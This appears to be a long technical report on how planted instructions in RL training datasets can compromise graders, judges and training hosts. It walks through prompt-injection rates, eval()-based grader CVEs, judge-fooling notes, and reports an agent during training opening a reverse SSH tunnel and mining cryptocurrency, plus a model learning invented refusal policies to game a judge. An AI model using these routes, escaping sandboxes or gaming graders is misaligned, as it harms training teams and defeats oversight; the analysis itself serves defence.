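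But the attacker loses some control with each move. verl uses the dataset's name to select the grader, and a team that merges several datasets may change that name. When Prime Intellect's software combines environments, it adds a label to every row and uses the label to choose the scoring rules. A row written for prime_math could therefore end up with a grader that only compares numbers, and its string would have no effect.

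Subsampling removes rows by chance. Senghaas and colleagues built their set of 21,200 maths problems from four public datasets. By Huang and colleagues' counts, three of those four hold about 172,000 rows, including duplicates, so most rows, good or bad, were left out. If a team keeps each row with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others, a single planted row has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of twenty different planted rows survives is about 88 per cent. One row can be enough once it reaches the model, but an attacker who wanted to be confident of getting one through would need to plant more, and each additional row gives somebody another chance to notice.

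Deleting a planted row from the original dataset would not remove it from the copies, which would be hard to find. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1 per cent listed their training datasets. Of 3,338 datasets in the same audit, 34.7 per cent had no README, the file that normally describes where the data came from.

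## Will a model obey an instruction planted in a training problem?

A planted instruction that gets through a team's filters has no effect unless the model follows it. In published tests of prompt injection, models followed the injected text from less than 1 per cent to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how much work went into the text. None of these tests took place during an ordinary training run, where the injected text appears in an unusual position and the model attempts the same problem many times.

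### Where a training problem stands in the instruction hierarchy

Developers train models to give some instructions more weight than others. OpenAI introduced this scheme in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each piece of text the model receives has a privilege level. The system message, which sets the overall rules, ranks highest, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and finally the output of the model's tools, such as web pages and emails. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

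Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a coffee recipe, and one of the web pages it reads contains an instruction to reply only with the word BANANA. The page ranks below the user, so a model trained on the hierarchy should ignore the instruction and give the recipe. If the same instruction is in the problem about Katy's coffee, it is part of the user's message and ranks equally with the question, so the hierarchy gives the model no reason to ignore it. Users often add conditions to a request or change their minds halfway through, so a model that has learned to follow its users might reasonably write BANANA.

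A team could put its own formatting rule in the system message. Planted text that contradicted the rule would then conflict with a higher-ranking message, and many models have been trained to follow the higher-ranking message in such cases. But a rule that the answer must come after four hash signs doesn't specify what the answer should be, so planted text could comply with the rule and still change the answer.

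*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it reads like a command. Whoever writes a maths problem has authority over the question and usually over the form of the answer. The matrix problem in *e3 math easy*, for example, includes an instruction to give the zero matrix if no inverse exists. The problem's writer has no authority over what runs on the team's machines. But the model can't see the grader, so it can't tell that an odd request about the form of an answer is really a request to the machine. It might still notice that program code is a strange answer to a question about matrices.

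### What tests on finished models have found

The closest experiment to a planted maths problem is in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The system message described the real task, and the user's message included an unrelated second task with an instruction to attend to it. DeepSeek-R1 normally solved 96.1 per cent of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but it solved less than 4 per cent with any of the five kinds of added task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 98.0 per cent to between 69.2 and 95.7 per cent. Ordinary injections without a second task to solve also worked, reducing DeepSeek-R1 to below 1 per cent and Claude to 80.3 per cent.

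These figures measure lost accuracy rather than obedience. A model that fails to solve the maths problem may have solved the other task, mixed up the two or run out of space. An attack on a grader needs a specific string in a specific place, so it would probably succeed less often than these figures suggest.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested something closer to the attacker's goal. They built 90 cases in which an AI agent doing a legitimate job has to read material containing planted text. In one, a buyer in a dispute gives false grounds for a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's records authorise only $899.99. If the attack works, the agent still issues a refund, as its user asked, but for the wrong amount, which the researchers call task tampering. An instruction planted in a maths problem has a similar effect, because the model still gives an answer in the usual place but the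 attacker determines its content.

Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 11.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1. Telling the agent what outcome to pursue worked 15.0 per cent of the time, while misstating the rules for the decision worked 21.2 per cent. Tests that use only direct commands may therefore understate the problem.

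In a labelled sample of runs, GLM-5 explicitly identified manipulation in only about 5 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 in about 19 per cent, so a team can't count on a model to warn it. The agents also had two advantages that a model in training lacks: the planted text came from a tool, and the user's request made clear which source took priority.

Success rates also depend on how well the attacker has prepared. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, October 2025) introduced RL-Hammer, a method for training a small model to write injections. In its tests, unpolished requests never worked against GPT-4o or GPT-5, but the trained model's versions of them worked 98 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 72 per cent against GPT-5. Both models are now old, but the gap is a reason not to take a 0 per cent success rate to mean that a model is immune.

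Injections tuned to one model often failed on another. Those tuned to GPT-4o worked against GPT-5 only 1 per cent of the time. An attacker therefore needs a model similar to the target to practise on, which is much harder to get when a company is training a private model than when a team starts from one that anybody can download.

Newer models resist injections much better. OpenAI trained a specialised model, GPT-Red, to find injections and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues set GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from an outside competition, fewer than 4 per cent of its attacks succeeded. In tests of direct injection, resistance to one especially effective kind of attack rose from 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 per cent for GPT-5.6. Resistance was lower, between just over 50 and 89 per cent, on the hardest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had kept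 out of training.

Developers also publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8 per cent against the older GPT-5.5. The small difference between the two GPT models is hard to reconcile with the clear improvement OpenAI measured. One likely reason is that GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while Anthropic's comparison used different ones. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

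According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attack arrives directly in the chat and fails more often when it arrives through tools. A planted training problem also arrives as the user's message, but the low failure rate for direct attacks may not apply to it. Tests of direct injection typically give the model a higher-ranking rule to protect, such as never revealing a PIN, and a maths problem usually comes with no such rule.

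Test results may also fail to carry over because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 express this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Nobody knows whether a model would treat a training problem as a test.

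No published study appears to have measured how often a model obeys an instruction planted in an ordinary training problem while it is being trained. Two studies come close. Wallace and colleagues tracked attack success while training an attacking model and its targets together, but they rewarded the targets for resisting, and ordinary maths training doesn't include that reward. Guo and colleagues planted problems in real training runs, but they measured the backdoor the models learned, not whether the models obeyed a planted string. A simple way to measure obedience directly would be to add a harmless request for BANANA to a few hundred GSM8K problems, train a model on them in an isolated environment, and count how often the word appears after the four hash signs that mark the final answer.

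### Base models, instruction-tuned models and models late in training

Even that experiment wouldn't produce a single figure, because the model changes as it trains and teams start from different kinds of model.

A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or prioritize some over others. If Katy's problem includes a request to write BANANA, the model might solve the problem, invent another one like it, or write BANANA because it seems a plausible continuation. Some teams start reinforcement learning from a base model. Such a model would probably obey a planted instruction less reliably than an instruction-tuned model, at least at first, although no published figure confirms this.

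An instruction-tuned model has learned to do what the user's message asks, and small open models are often easy to influence. In tests by Wen and colleagues, unpolished injections worked 31 per cent of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but never against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model of the same size trained to resist injection. A team that fine-tunes a small public model therefore can't rely much on the figures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards.

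Late in training, a model has solved thousands of similar problems and may ignore planted text out of habit. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against a model's training habits, includes a familiar type of puzzle about animals on a farm, but asks how many kinds of animal there are instead of how many of each. A model that does the usual calculation has failed to follow the instruction. The same habit would be useful to a training team, because a model that always solves the usual problem won't follow an instruction planted in it.

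But extensive training in mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a planted instruction, as DeepSeek-R1's collapse shows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of training by comparing versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with and without reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. They conclude that this training made the model easier to distract, but in their table the trained version did better with an arithmetic distractor, getting 12.4 per cent of the MATH problems right against 9.8 per cent for the other version. The column labels may have been swapped, which would explain the mismatch. Until this is resolved, the comparison can't show whether such training makes a model more or less obedient.

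A model can become more resistant to injection during training. OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, and the model's resistance grew as training went on. An early version of GPT-5.6 from the same run would presumably have been easier to fool than the released model. Published rates of successful injection describe the released model, so they may understate how often a model would obey a planted instruction that appears early in training.

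### What repetition does to a low rate

A rate of obedience that would be acceptable in a chatbot may be too high in a training run, because the model attempts each problem many times. If each rollout has an independent chance $q$ of obeying, the chance that at least one of $n$ rollouts obeys is $1-(1-q)^n$. Guo and colleagues used 8 rollouts per problem and 5 passes through the dataset, which makes 40 attempts at each problem. A larger run might use 16 rollouts and 10 passes, which makes 160. Ten passes is realistic. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes a GRPO run on verl-based software that went through its 200 training tasks ten times.

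| Chance that one rollout obeys | At least one success in 40 attempts | At least one success in 160 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.2% | 8% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

To keep the risk from a single planted row below 1 per cent over 160 attempts, a model would have to obey the planted instruction less than about once in 16,000 attempts. Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt is excellent by current standards but about 30 times too high. More planted rows make the requirement stricter. With a hundred rows and 160 attempts at each, even a rate of 0.01 per cent would give the attacker about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

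### Why the formula can mislead

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. System cards that report both single and repeated attempts allow a test of this assumption. Besides the results in the Opus 5 card, VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
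| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than the formula predicts. The gap between the actual and predicted results is small for 15 attempts and large for 200. The same Opus 4.6 model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so the setting also matters a great deal.

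The most likely explanation is that some attacks work fairly often and others never do. Suppose a model obeys one of ten planted rows 10 per cent of the time and always ignores the other nine. The average success rate is 1 per cent, for which the formula gives an 80 per cent chance of at least one success in 160 attempts. But an attacker who planted only one of these rows, chosen at random, would have about a 10 per cent chance, because the row that works would almost certainly succeed at some point and the other nine never would. An average rate from a benchmark therefore overstates the risk from a single row.

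Benchmarks can also miss instructions that models obey only rarely. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next word, so repeating a test gives much the same answer. Training needs variety, and Guo and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0, which allows less likely answers. In their preliminary tests, taking more samples brought out harmful answers that the models rarely gave in a single sample. A planted instruction could fail a single test at temperature 0 and still succeed once in several hundred rollouts.

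Rollouts for a single row are independent random draws as long as the weights stay the same, as they do within a batch. The formula is then correct if $q$ is the rate for that row. Between passes the model learns, and $q$ changes.

### What the model learns from a planted row

In GRPO, a rollout's effect on the model depends on how its reward compares with those of the rest of its group. Suppose that one of eight rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than it discourages any one failure.

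Suppose one of the eight rollouts obeys a planted instruction and earns 0, as the answer BANANA would for Katy's problem. The push it receives depends on the rewards the other seven earn.

| The other seven rollouts | Advantage of the obeying rollout | Advantage of each correct rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Seven correct | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Three correct, four wrong | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| One correct, six wrong | −0.38 | +2.65 |
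| Seven wrong | 0 | None are correct |

Training strongly discourages obedience on easy problems, but on hard ones an obeying rollout gets only the same mild penalty as an honest mistake. If every rollout fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about obedience from that group. Wen and colleagues saw the same effect when training an attacker. Their injection writer barely improved when trained only against well-defended models, because almost every attempt failed.

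GRPO can penalise an obeying answer only if the model produces one. With 16 rollouts and a $q$ of 1 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups would contain no obeying rollout. The correct answers in those groups still gain probability, which may gradually make BANANA less likely, but those updates don't penalise it directly. The usual form of GRPO also limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of any one token. Guo and colleagues set the limit at 20 per cent in either direction.

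Training would instead teach the model to obey if obedience earned the reward. Someone who wrote the whole row could store BANANA as the reference answer, and a lone obeying rollout would then get +2.65. In Guo and colleagues' poisoned problems, models could earn the reward by giving a harmful answer and lost it by refusing. The Qwen model's sharp rise in harmful answers, described earlier, was typical of the five models in their main tests. A small reasoning model gave harmful answers to 22.5 per cent of triggered requests before training on the maths set and 84.2 per cent afterwards, and thinking for longer did not help it resist. However, simply telling a model to give harmful answers often made it more likely to refuse. An open request for something that looks dangerous may fail in the same way.

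*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to tampering with preference labels, which are human judgements about which of two answers is better. GRPO with rule-based rewards doesn't use these labels. Planted text can still reach it through the problems and reference answers, which come from outside sources.

Even when training discourages obedience, it may do so too late. If $q$ starts at 1 per cent and halves after each of ten passes, with 16 rollouts per pass, the chance of at least one obeying rollout across the ten passes is about 27 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if $q$ stays at 1 per cent. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the first pass, before the model has learned anything from the planted row.

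## Where else does training software execute what a model writes?

The matrix comparison in verl ran the model's answer as Python. Other training software executes formulas, whole programs and the commands that AI agents issue. Sometimes this is a programmer's mistake, but it can also be the only way to check whether the model did the task.

### Formulas that turn into Python

SymPy, an open-source Python library for algebra, can check whether two formulas, such as x + 1 and x + 0.5 + 0.5, are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the difference to see if it is zero. A grader first needs to convert the text into a formula, and many use SymPy's parse_expr() to do so.

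According to SymPy's *Parsing* documentation page, parse_expr() splits text into pieces, turns unknown names into mathematical symbols and whole numbers into exact integers, and joins the result into a line of Python, which it runs with eval(). It turns the answer BANANA into a symbol, whereas plain eval() would stop with an error. But `print("hello")` would still run as a function call and print the word on the machine that does the grading. The page warns against using the function on "unsanitized input", meaning text that nobody has made safe, such as a model's answer.

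Two advisories from 25 August 2026 concern developers who used it that way. Both are about QWED, open-source software that checks language models' output, including mathematics, before anyone relies on it.

OSV's *CVE-2026-55546* (2026) covers QWED-MCP, which offers these checks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. One QWED-MCP function passed an expression and a claimed result to `parse_expr()` after only replacing the caret in expressions such as `x^2` with Python's power operator. An attacker could therefore use a hostile string to run commands with the permissions of the QWED process, read its secrets or contact internal services. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw.

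The main QWED package, which runs as a web service, also called parse_expr(). According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55585* (2026), expressions reached that function through two addresses, one for single expressions and one for batches. Users needed an account, but by default anyone could create one. Version 5.1.2 fixed the flaw, and SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55585* reports that the developers had to replace 17 calls to parse_expr().

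The flaw in QWED-MCP scores 9.8 on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, and the one in the web service scores 8.8. This order is misleading because QWED-MCP doesn't offer the faulty function to models by default, so an attacker needs another program that calls it with outside text. The web service was open to anybody who signed up, and its flaw scores lower because CVSS counts an account as a privilege. Neither advisory mentions a training run, but a team that used the QWED-MCP function to grade rollouts would be supplying the program the attacker needs.

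### The same mistake in 2023

Application developers had made this mistake three years earlier. LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, included a component called LLMMathChain that answered maths questions by asking a model to translate them into Python and running the result with exec(). Unlike eval(), which takes a single expression, exec() runs whole blocks of code. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official record of the flaw, is dated 5 April 2023 and states that a prompt injection could execute arbitrary code. The flaw affected LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

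The path is the same as in verl, except that in LangChain the text would usually come from a user typing a question.

Six months after the first flaw became public, LangChain's developers added a second component that runs a model's maths, LLMSymbolicMathChain, to an experimental package. It used SymPy's sympify(), which also relies on eval(), though its name doesn't suggest that it runs code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026) lists versions 0.1.17 to 0.3.0 of that package as affected by the flaw, CVE-2024-46946. A training team that searches its graders only for eval() and exec() would miss both parse_expr() and sympify().

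### Graders copied from other graders

Developers of maths graders copy heavily from one another's code, so one programmer's shortcut can end up in many training libraries. One example is the grader in AReaL, a training library from the Chinese company Ant Group. According to a comment in the code, which appears in inclusionAI's *Fix the dependency of a virtual environment for sympy==1.12*, most of the grader's logic comes from the software released with the MATH benchmark. The grader also borrows from Microsoft's CRITIC and ToRA, OpenAI's PRM800K, and DeepSeek-Math.

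verl's matrix branch could have come from one of these, but AReaL's version gives no support for that. It compares matrices without eval(). It removes the markers at either end, splits the rest into rows at the double backslashes and into cells at the ampersands, and compares the cells in pairs. For the two-by-two matrix of zeros, that means comparing 0 with 0 four times. Whatever AReaL took from the four projects, it has no eval() in this step.

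The file *grader.py*, in a Hugging Face user's upload named after VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that read images, matches verl much more closely. It credits MATH, ToRA, CRITIC and PRM800K and has an NVIDIA copyright notice from 2024. Its matrix branch has the same two conditions as verl's, followed by two calls to eval(). It also contains handle_pi(), the function in which ZeroPath reported verl's other unsafe evaluation. The two files probably derive from the same earlier code. The upload doesn't show who wrote the matrix branch or which project copied it from which, and the NVIDIA notice doesn't establish who wrote a particular line.

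In the uploaded copy, a typo probably keeps the matrix branch from running. Python reads `\b` in an ordinary string as a backspace character, so the code looks for a backspace followed by "egin{pmatrix}", which no normal LaTeX answer contains. verl's version can't have this typo, because ZAST.AI's test triggered the branch. If verl's grader was derived from a copy like this one, someone may have enabled the dangerous code by correcting the string.

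The handle_pi() function doesn't have this mistake. It is meant to turn an answer such as 24 + 4π into a number by replacing π with 3.14159… and evaluating the result with eval(). It doesn't require the reference answer to be a matrix. If verl's version works the same way, a team that counts only its matrix problems will underestimate its exposure.

AReaL's grader avoids eval() for matrices but can still call it through SymPy. When simpler comparisons fail, the grader tries parse_latex(), parse_expr() and latex2sympy in turn. parse_latex() uses a fixed set of rules for what counts as a formula. If it raises an error, the grader passes the text to parse_expr() without restrictions, which SymPy's documentation warns against. Nobody appears to have published an advisory or a demonstration for AReaL, so it is unknown how easily an attacker could get a harmful string to parse_expr().

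The AReaL code also parses the reference answer the same way it parses the model's answer. So does the uploaded grader, whose handle_pi() processes both. Text in a downloaded dataset's reference answers might therefore reach eval() without any model having to write it, which would remove the attacker's least reliable step. Cleaning only the rollouts would leave this path open.

Copying also makes flaws harder to track. Trinity-RFT, another training library, adapted its maths checker from Qwen2.5-Math's, according to ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*. Verl contains code copied from other projects, and other projects copy from verl. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* credits a verl file, though not the one with the flaw. Reusing code doesn't by itself make either project vulnerable. But security scanners usually look up a package's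 name and version, so an alert about verl wouldn't reach a project that had pasted the flawed function into its own code.

Graders can parse mathematics without executing it. Math-Verify, a separate grader that verl also supports, uses a grammar to convert LaTeX into SymPy formulas and handles matrices as a special case, according to Ecosyste.ms. The newer of SymPy's two LaTeX parsers doesn't yet support matrices, however, and gaps like this may help explain why programmers write their own matrix code.

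### Graders that have to run programs

For coding tasks, the grader has to execute what the model writes. If the task is to write a function that adds two numbers, the grader runs the function on 2 and 3 and checks that it returns 5. Programmers call this check a unit test.

Two of the obstacles in a maths grader are missing when unit tests grade code. The extraction step can't reject program code, because code is the expected answer. The reward also may not discourage the model from obeying an injected instruction. A model that obeys an instruction in a maths problem usually gets the answer wrong, but unit tests normally check only what a program returns. A function that prints "hello" and then returns the expected 5 passes its test and earns the full reward. If seven other rollouts fail, GRPO strongly reinforces the program that printed "hello".

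*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by an Alibaba-linked team, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes software. Each coding task came with a description, a recipe for building the software environment, commands to compile and test the program, and unit tests. As with shared environments, someone who supplied the whole package could put harmful code in the build commands without needing to plant an instruction for the model.

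But much of the text behind ROME's tasks came from outsiders who contributed only text. The team drew on terminal sessions from developer forums and on more than 20,000 GitHub repositories, including their issues (public posts in which users report bugs). One AI agent turned this material into draft tasks, another built and tested the environments, and a third reviewed the results. Well before training began, an instruction planted in a bug report could therefore influence a model that could run code. One data-filtering stage also ran the agents' recorded work to see whether it passed the tests.

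The team isolated this work with its own system, ROCK, which runs each task in a separate sandbox, so the other tasks on the machine keep running if an agent crashes or damages its files. ROCK also limits each sandbox's network access and uses a small proxy program to control outgoing connections.

Running training software in a container, a packaged environment with its own files, doesn't provide the same protection. AReaL's installation guide starts the container in privileged mode and connects it directly to the host machine's network. These settings can make graphics processors and fast connections between machines easier to use, but privileged mode removes most of the barriers between the container and the host. The same update also stopped giving the maths check its own Python virtual environment. This barely reduced security, because a virtual environment separates package versions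 and doesn't restrict what a program can do.

### Agents that act before anyone grades them

An agent's rollout is a series of actions, whereas a maths rollout is text that has no effect until a grader reads it. An agent asked to fix a bug might list the files, open one, change a line and run the tests. Its tools execute each command before the model writes the next, and the grader scores the whole series at the end.

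A planted instruction could therefore take effect in the middle of a rollout. *Let It Flow* notes that the rollout stage in agent training can last hundreds of seconds, so a harmful command might run several minutes before the rollout receives any reward. A reward of 0 would make the command less likely next time, but it wouldn't close a network connection or recover a stolen password. ROME's training framework also discards rollouts that began under model weights that are now too old, so training never penalises the commands in them, even though they have already run.

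The team saw harmful actions of this kind during ROME's training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with rollouts in which the agent had used tools and run code.

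In the most serious case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer send commands in. Firewalls that block only incoming connections don't stop this. The agent had also used some of the training job's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (March 2026) brought the incident to a wider audience.

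Nobody is known to have planted an instruction in ROME's tasks. The team found no request for tunnels or mining in the task prompts, and attributed the behaviour to the agent's use of tools under reinforcement learning. The team didn't report whether it also searched the files and tool outputs the agent had read, which could have contained a planted instruction. Commands from training rollouts still got outside the intended sandbox, and commands prompted by a planted instruction could have got out the same way. The team also didn't explain how the traffic got past ROCK's network limits. Its training curves had shown no sign of the problem before the cloud provider's firewall gave the first warning.

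Agents also give an attacker more places to put the text. When the ROME team later built safety exercises, it placed hostile material in prompts, software project files and tool descriptions. Under the instruction hierarchy, a model has more reason to ignore an instruction in a file than one in the problem, but a team that inspects only the prompts in its dataset would never see the file.

This kind of training has spread beyond a few specialised teams. Version 0.8.0 of verl introduced a companion project for training agents that write code, search and operate graphical interfaces, and it lets different rows of a dataset use different tool environments.

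### A parser outside the sandbox

Even a well-isolated tool needs software to pass it the model's request, and that software can also contain a sink. A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and some values as text. A program called a parser then converts the values into numbers, lists or other types the tool expects.

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had a flaw at this step, CVE-2025-9141. Its parser for the Qwen3-Coder model used eval() to convert values whose type it didn't recognise. If a tool expected a list, eval() would turn the text `[1, 2]` into one, just as verl's grader did with matrices, and it would run a function call in the same position. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) classes this as unsafe deserialization, an error in turning text or stored data back into a program's own objects. The code would run on the server that hosts the model, before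 the request ever reached the tool, so putting the tool in a sandbox would not have helped.

According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, the faulty parser dates from July 2025, and the flaw was disclosed and fixed on 20 August. It affected only versions from 0.10.0 to before 0.10.1.1. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, it could be exploited only if the operator had turned on automatic tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the value's type was missing or unrecognised.

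The flaw scored 8.8, and according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141*, it wasn't rated critical because exploiting it requires a valid login. That requirement offers less protection in a training run, because the training job is already authorised to use the server and submits whatever problems the dataset contains. Someone who planted a problem in the dataset wouldn't need to log in.

verl can use vLLM to generate rollouts, but this doesn't mean that its users were exposed. verl has tool parsers of its own, so a training run might never call vLLM's, and version 0.8.0 moved to a vLLM release much later than the fix. No published case shows the flaw being exploited through a training dataset.

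Of the cases in the table, only the verl flaw affects a grader built for training, and only the ROME incident happened during a training run.

| Sink | What the text should be | What can go wrong | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| eval() in a matrix comparison | A list of numbers | Python runs a function call inside the list | verl, CVE-2026-6878 |
| SymPy's parse_expr() | A formula | Python runs a function call in place of a formula | QWED, CVE-2026-55546 and CVE-2026-55585 |
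| SymPy's sympify() | A formula | The same as for parse_expr() | LangChain Experimental, CVE-2024-46946 |
| exec() in a maths application | A short program that calculates the answer | The program does something else | LangChain, CVE-2023-29374 |
| Unit tests for coding tasks | A program that solves the task | The program solves the task and also does harm | No known attack through a training problem |
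| An agent's shell and other tools | Commands needed for the task | Harmful commands run before grading | ROME, without a known planted instruction |
| eval() in a tool-call parser | A value for a tool | Code runs on the model server, outside the tool's sandbox | vLLM, CVE-2025-9141 |

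## What if the output is read by another model or becomes training data?

Some graders use a language model to mark the answer, with no eval() or shell. Code in a rollout doesn't run there, but the marking model reads the whole rollout and may follow an instruction in it. If it does, the attacker gains control of a reward, while the training host stays safe. Other pipelines save what a model writes and train on it later, so the damage ends up in a dataset or the next model.

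### Text addressed to the judge

Developers use LLM judges where no simple program can check the answer, as with essays. The judge receives the question, the rollout and often a reference answer, and returns a score. Suppose somebody adds a line to Katy's coffee problem telling the model to end its answer with a note asking the judge for full marks. The model answers 41, which is wrong, and adds the note. If the judge complies, the wrong answer earns the full reward.

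This works only if the model in training obeys the injected instruction and the judge then obeys the note in the model's answer. But an answer that fools a judge gets the full reward, while one that attacks verl's matrix grader normally gets 0. GRPO therefore reinforces the trick, and the model may start adding such notes to its answers even on problems that nobody has tampered with.

Lermen and Kvapil (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, demonstrated both steps in a test, though not in training. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 15 puzzles that required placing arithmetic signs between four numbers to reach a target, and a judge model accepted 8 of its answers. They then added text to each puzzle asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to copy out a passage that confused the judge about where the answer ended. The judge accepted 14 of the 15 answers, although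 the copied passage solved none of the puzzles and the judge's prompt clearly marked where each answer started and ended. The models are long out of date, but this is still the closest published match to a planted instruction aimed at a judge.

Newer models are much harder to fool with simple text. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton business school study, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade 72 student papers and 72 longer professional research papers on a scale from 0 to 10. They inserted an instruction to give top marks, either as a single sentence or a long paragraph, at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. They repeated every combination ten times, for roughly 40,000 gradings.

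Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the insertions raised scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average. Claude's scores barely changed. Only Gemini showed large increases, of more than 10 points when the text came early or in the middle of a long paper. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20 points. The three newer models mentioned the insertion in only 1.4 per cent of gradings, so a training team that reads its judge's comments would rarely learn of the attempt.

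The figures for Claude and GPT-5.2 can't be applied directly to training. A judge in a training run has to grade every rollout, which makes large models expensive, and published experiments often use judges with a few billion parameters. The Wharton insertions were also plain text that nobody had refined by trial and error. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, describes an attack that refined its text on a small open model, and reports success rates of 88 per cent against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79 per cent against GPT-4. Both targets are old, and the injections that Wen and colleagues tuned to GPT-4o rarely worked on GPT-5, so these rates probably don't apply to current judges.

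Training can refine prompt injections without any attacker. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. After several hundred steps, the model began to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented policy against them, falsely mark the end of its answer, and then praise its own refusal. The researchers found this pattern in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected.

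The trick also worked on stronger judges. One was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had generated the example scores and reasoning used to train the smaller judge. Its own training covered prompt injection, but it kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. Another was GPT-4.1, which was not used in the experiment's training. On a public benchmark, it preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time. Models trained from two other starting points did not do as well on that benchmark, so the result depends partly on the model. Nobody planted anything in this experiment, so it is evidence only about the second act of obedience. A judge that resists a crude request can still give high scores to text refined over hundreds of training steps.

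### How often the judge has to be fooled

Although one compliant rollout is enough to run code on a training host, a model barely changes after one undeserved reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how many such rewards it takes to change a model noticeably. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward, and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept. These included bare punctuation, false claims of correctness, fake system messages and instructions to the grader.

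They predicted which kind the model would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

$$E = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts in a training step, $p$ the share of rollouts that contain the worthless answer, and $f$ the share of those that the judge accepts. The result is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone picked the right one in only 6.

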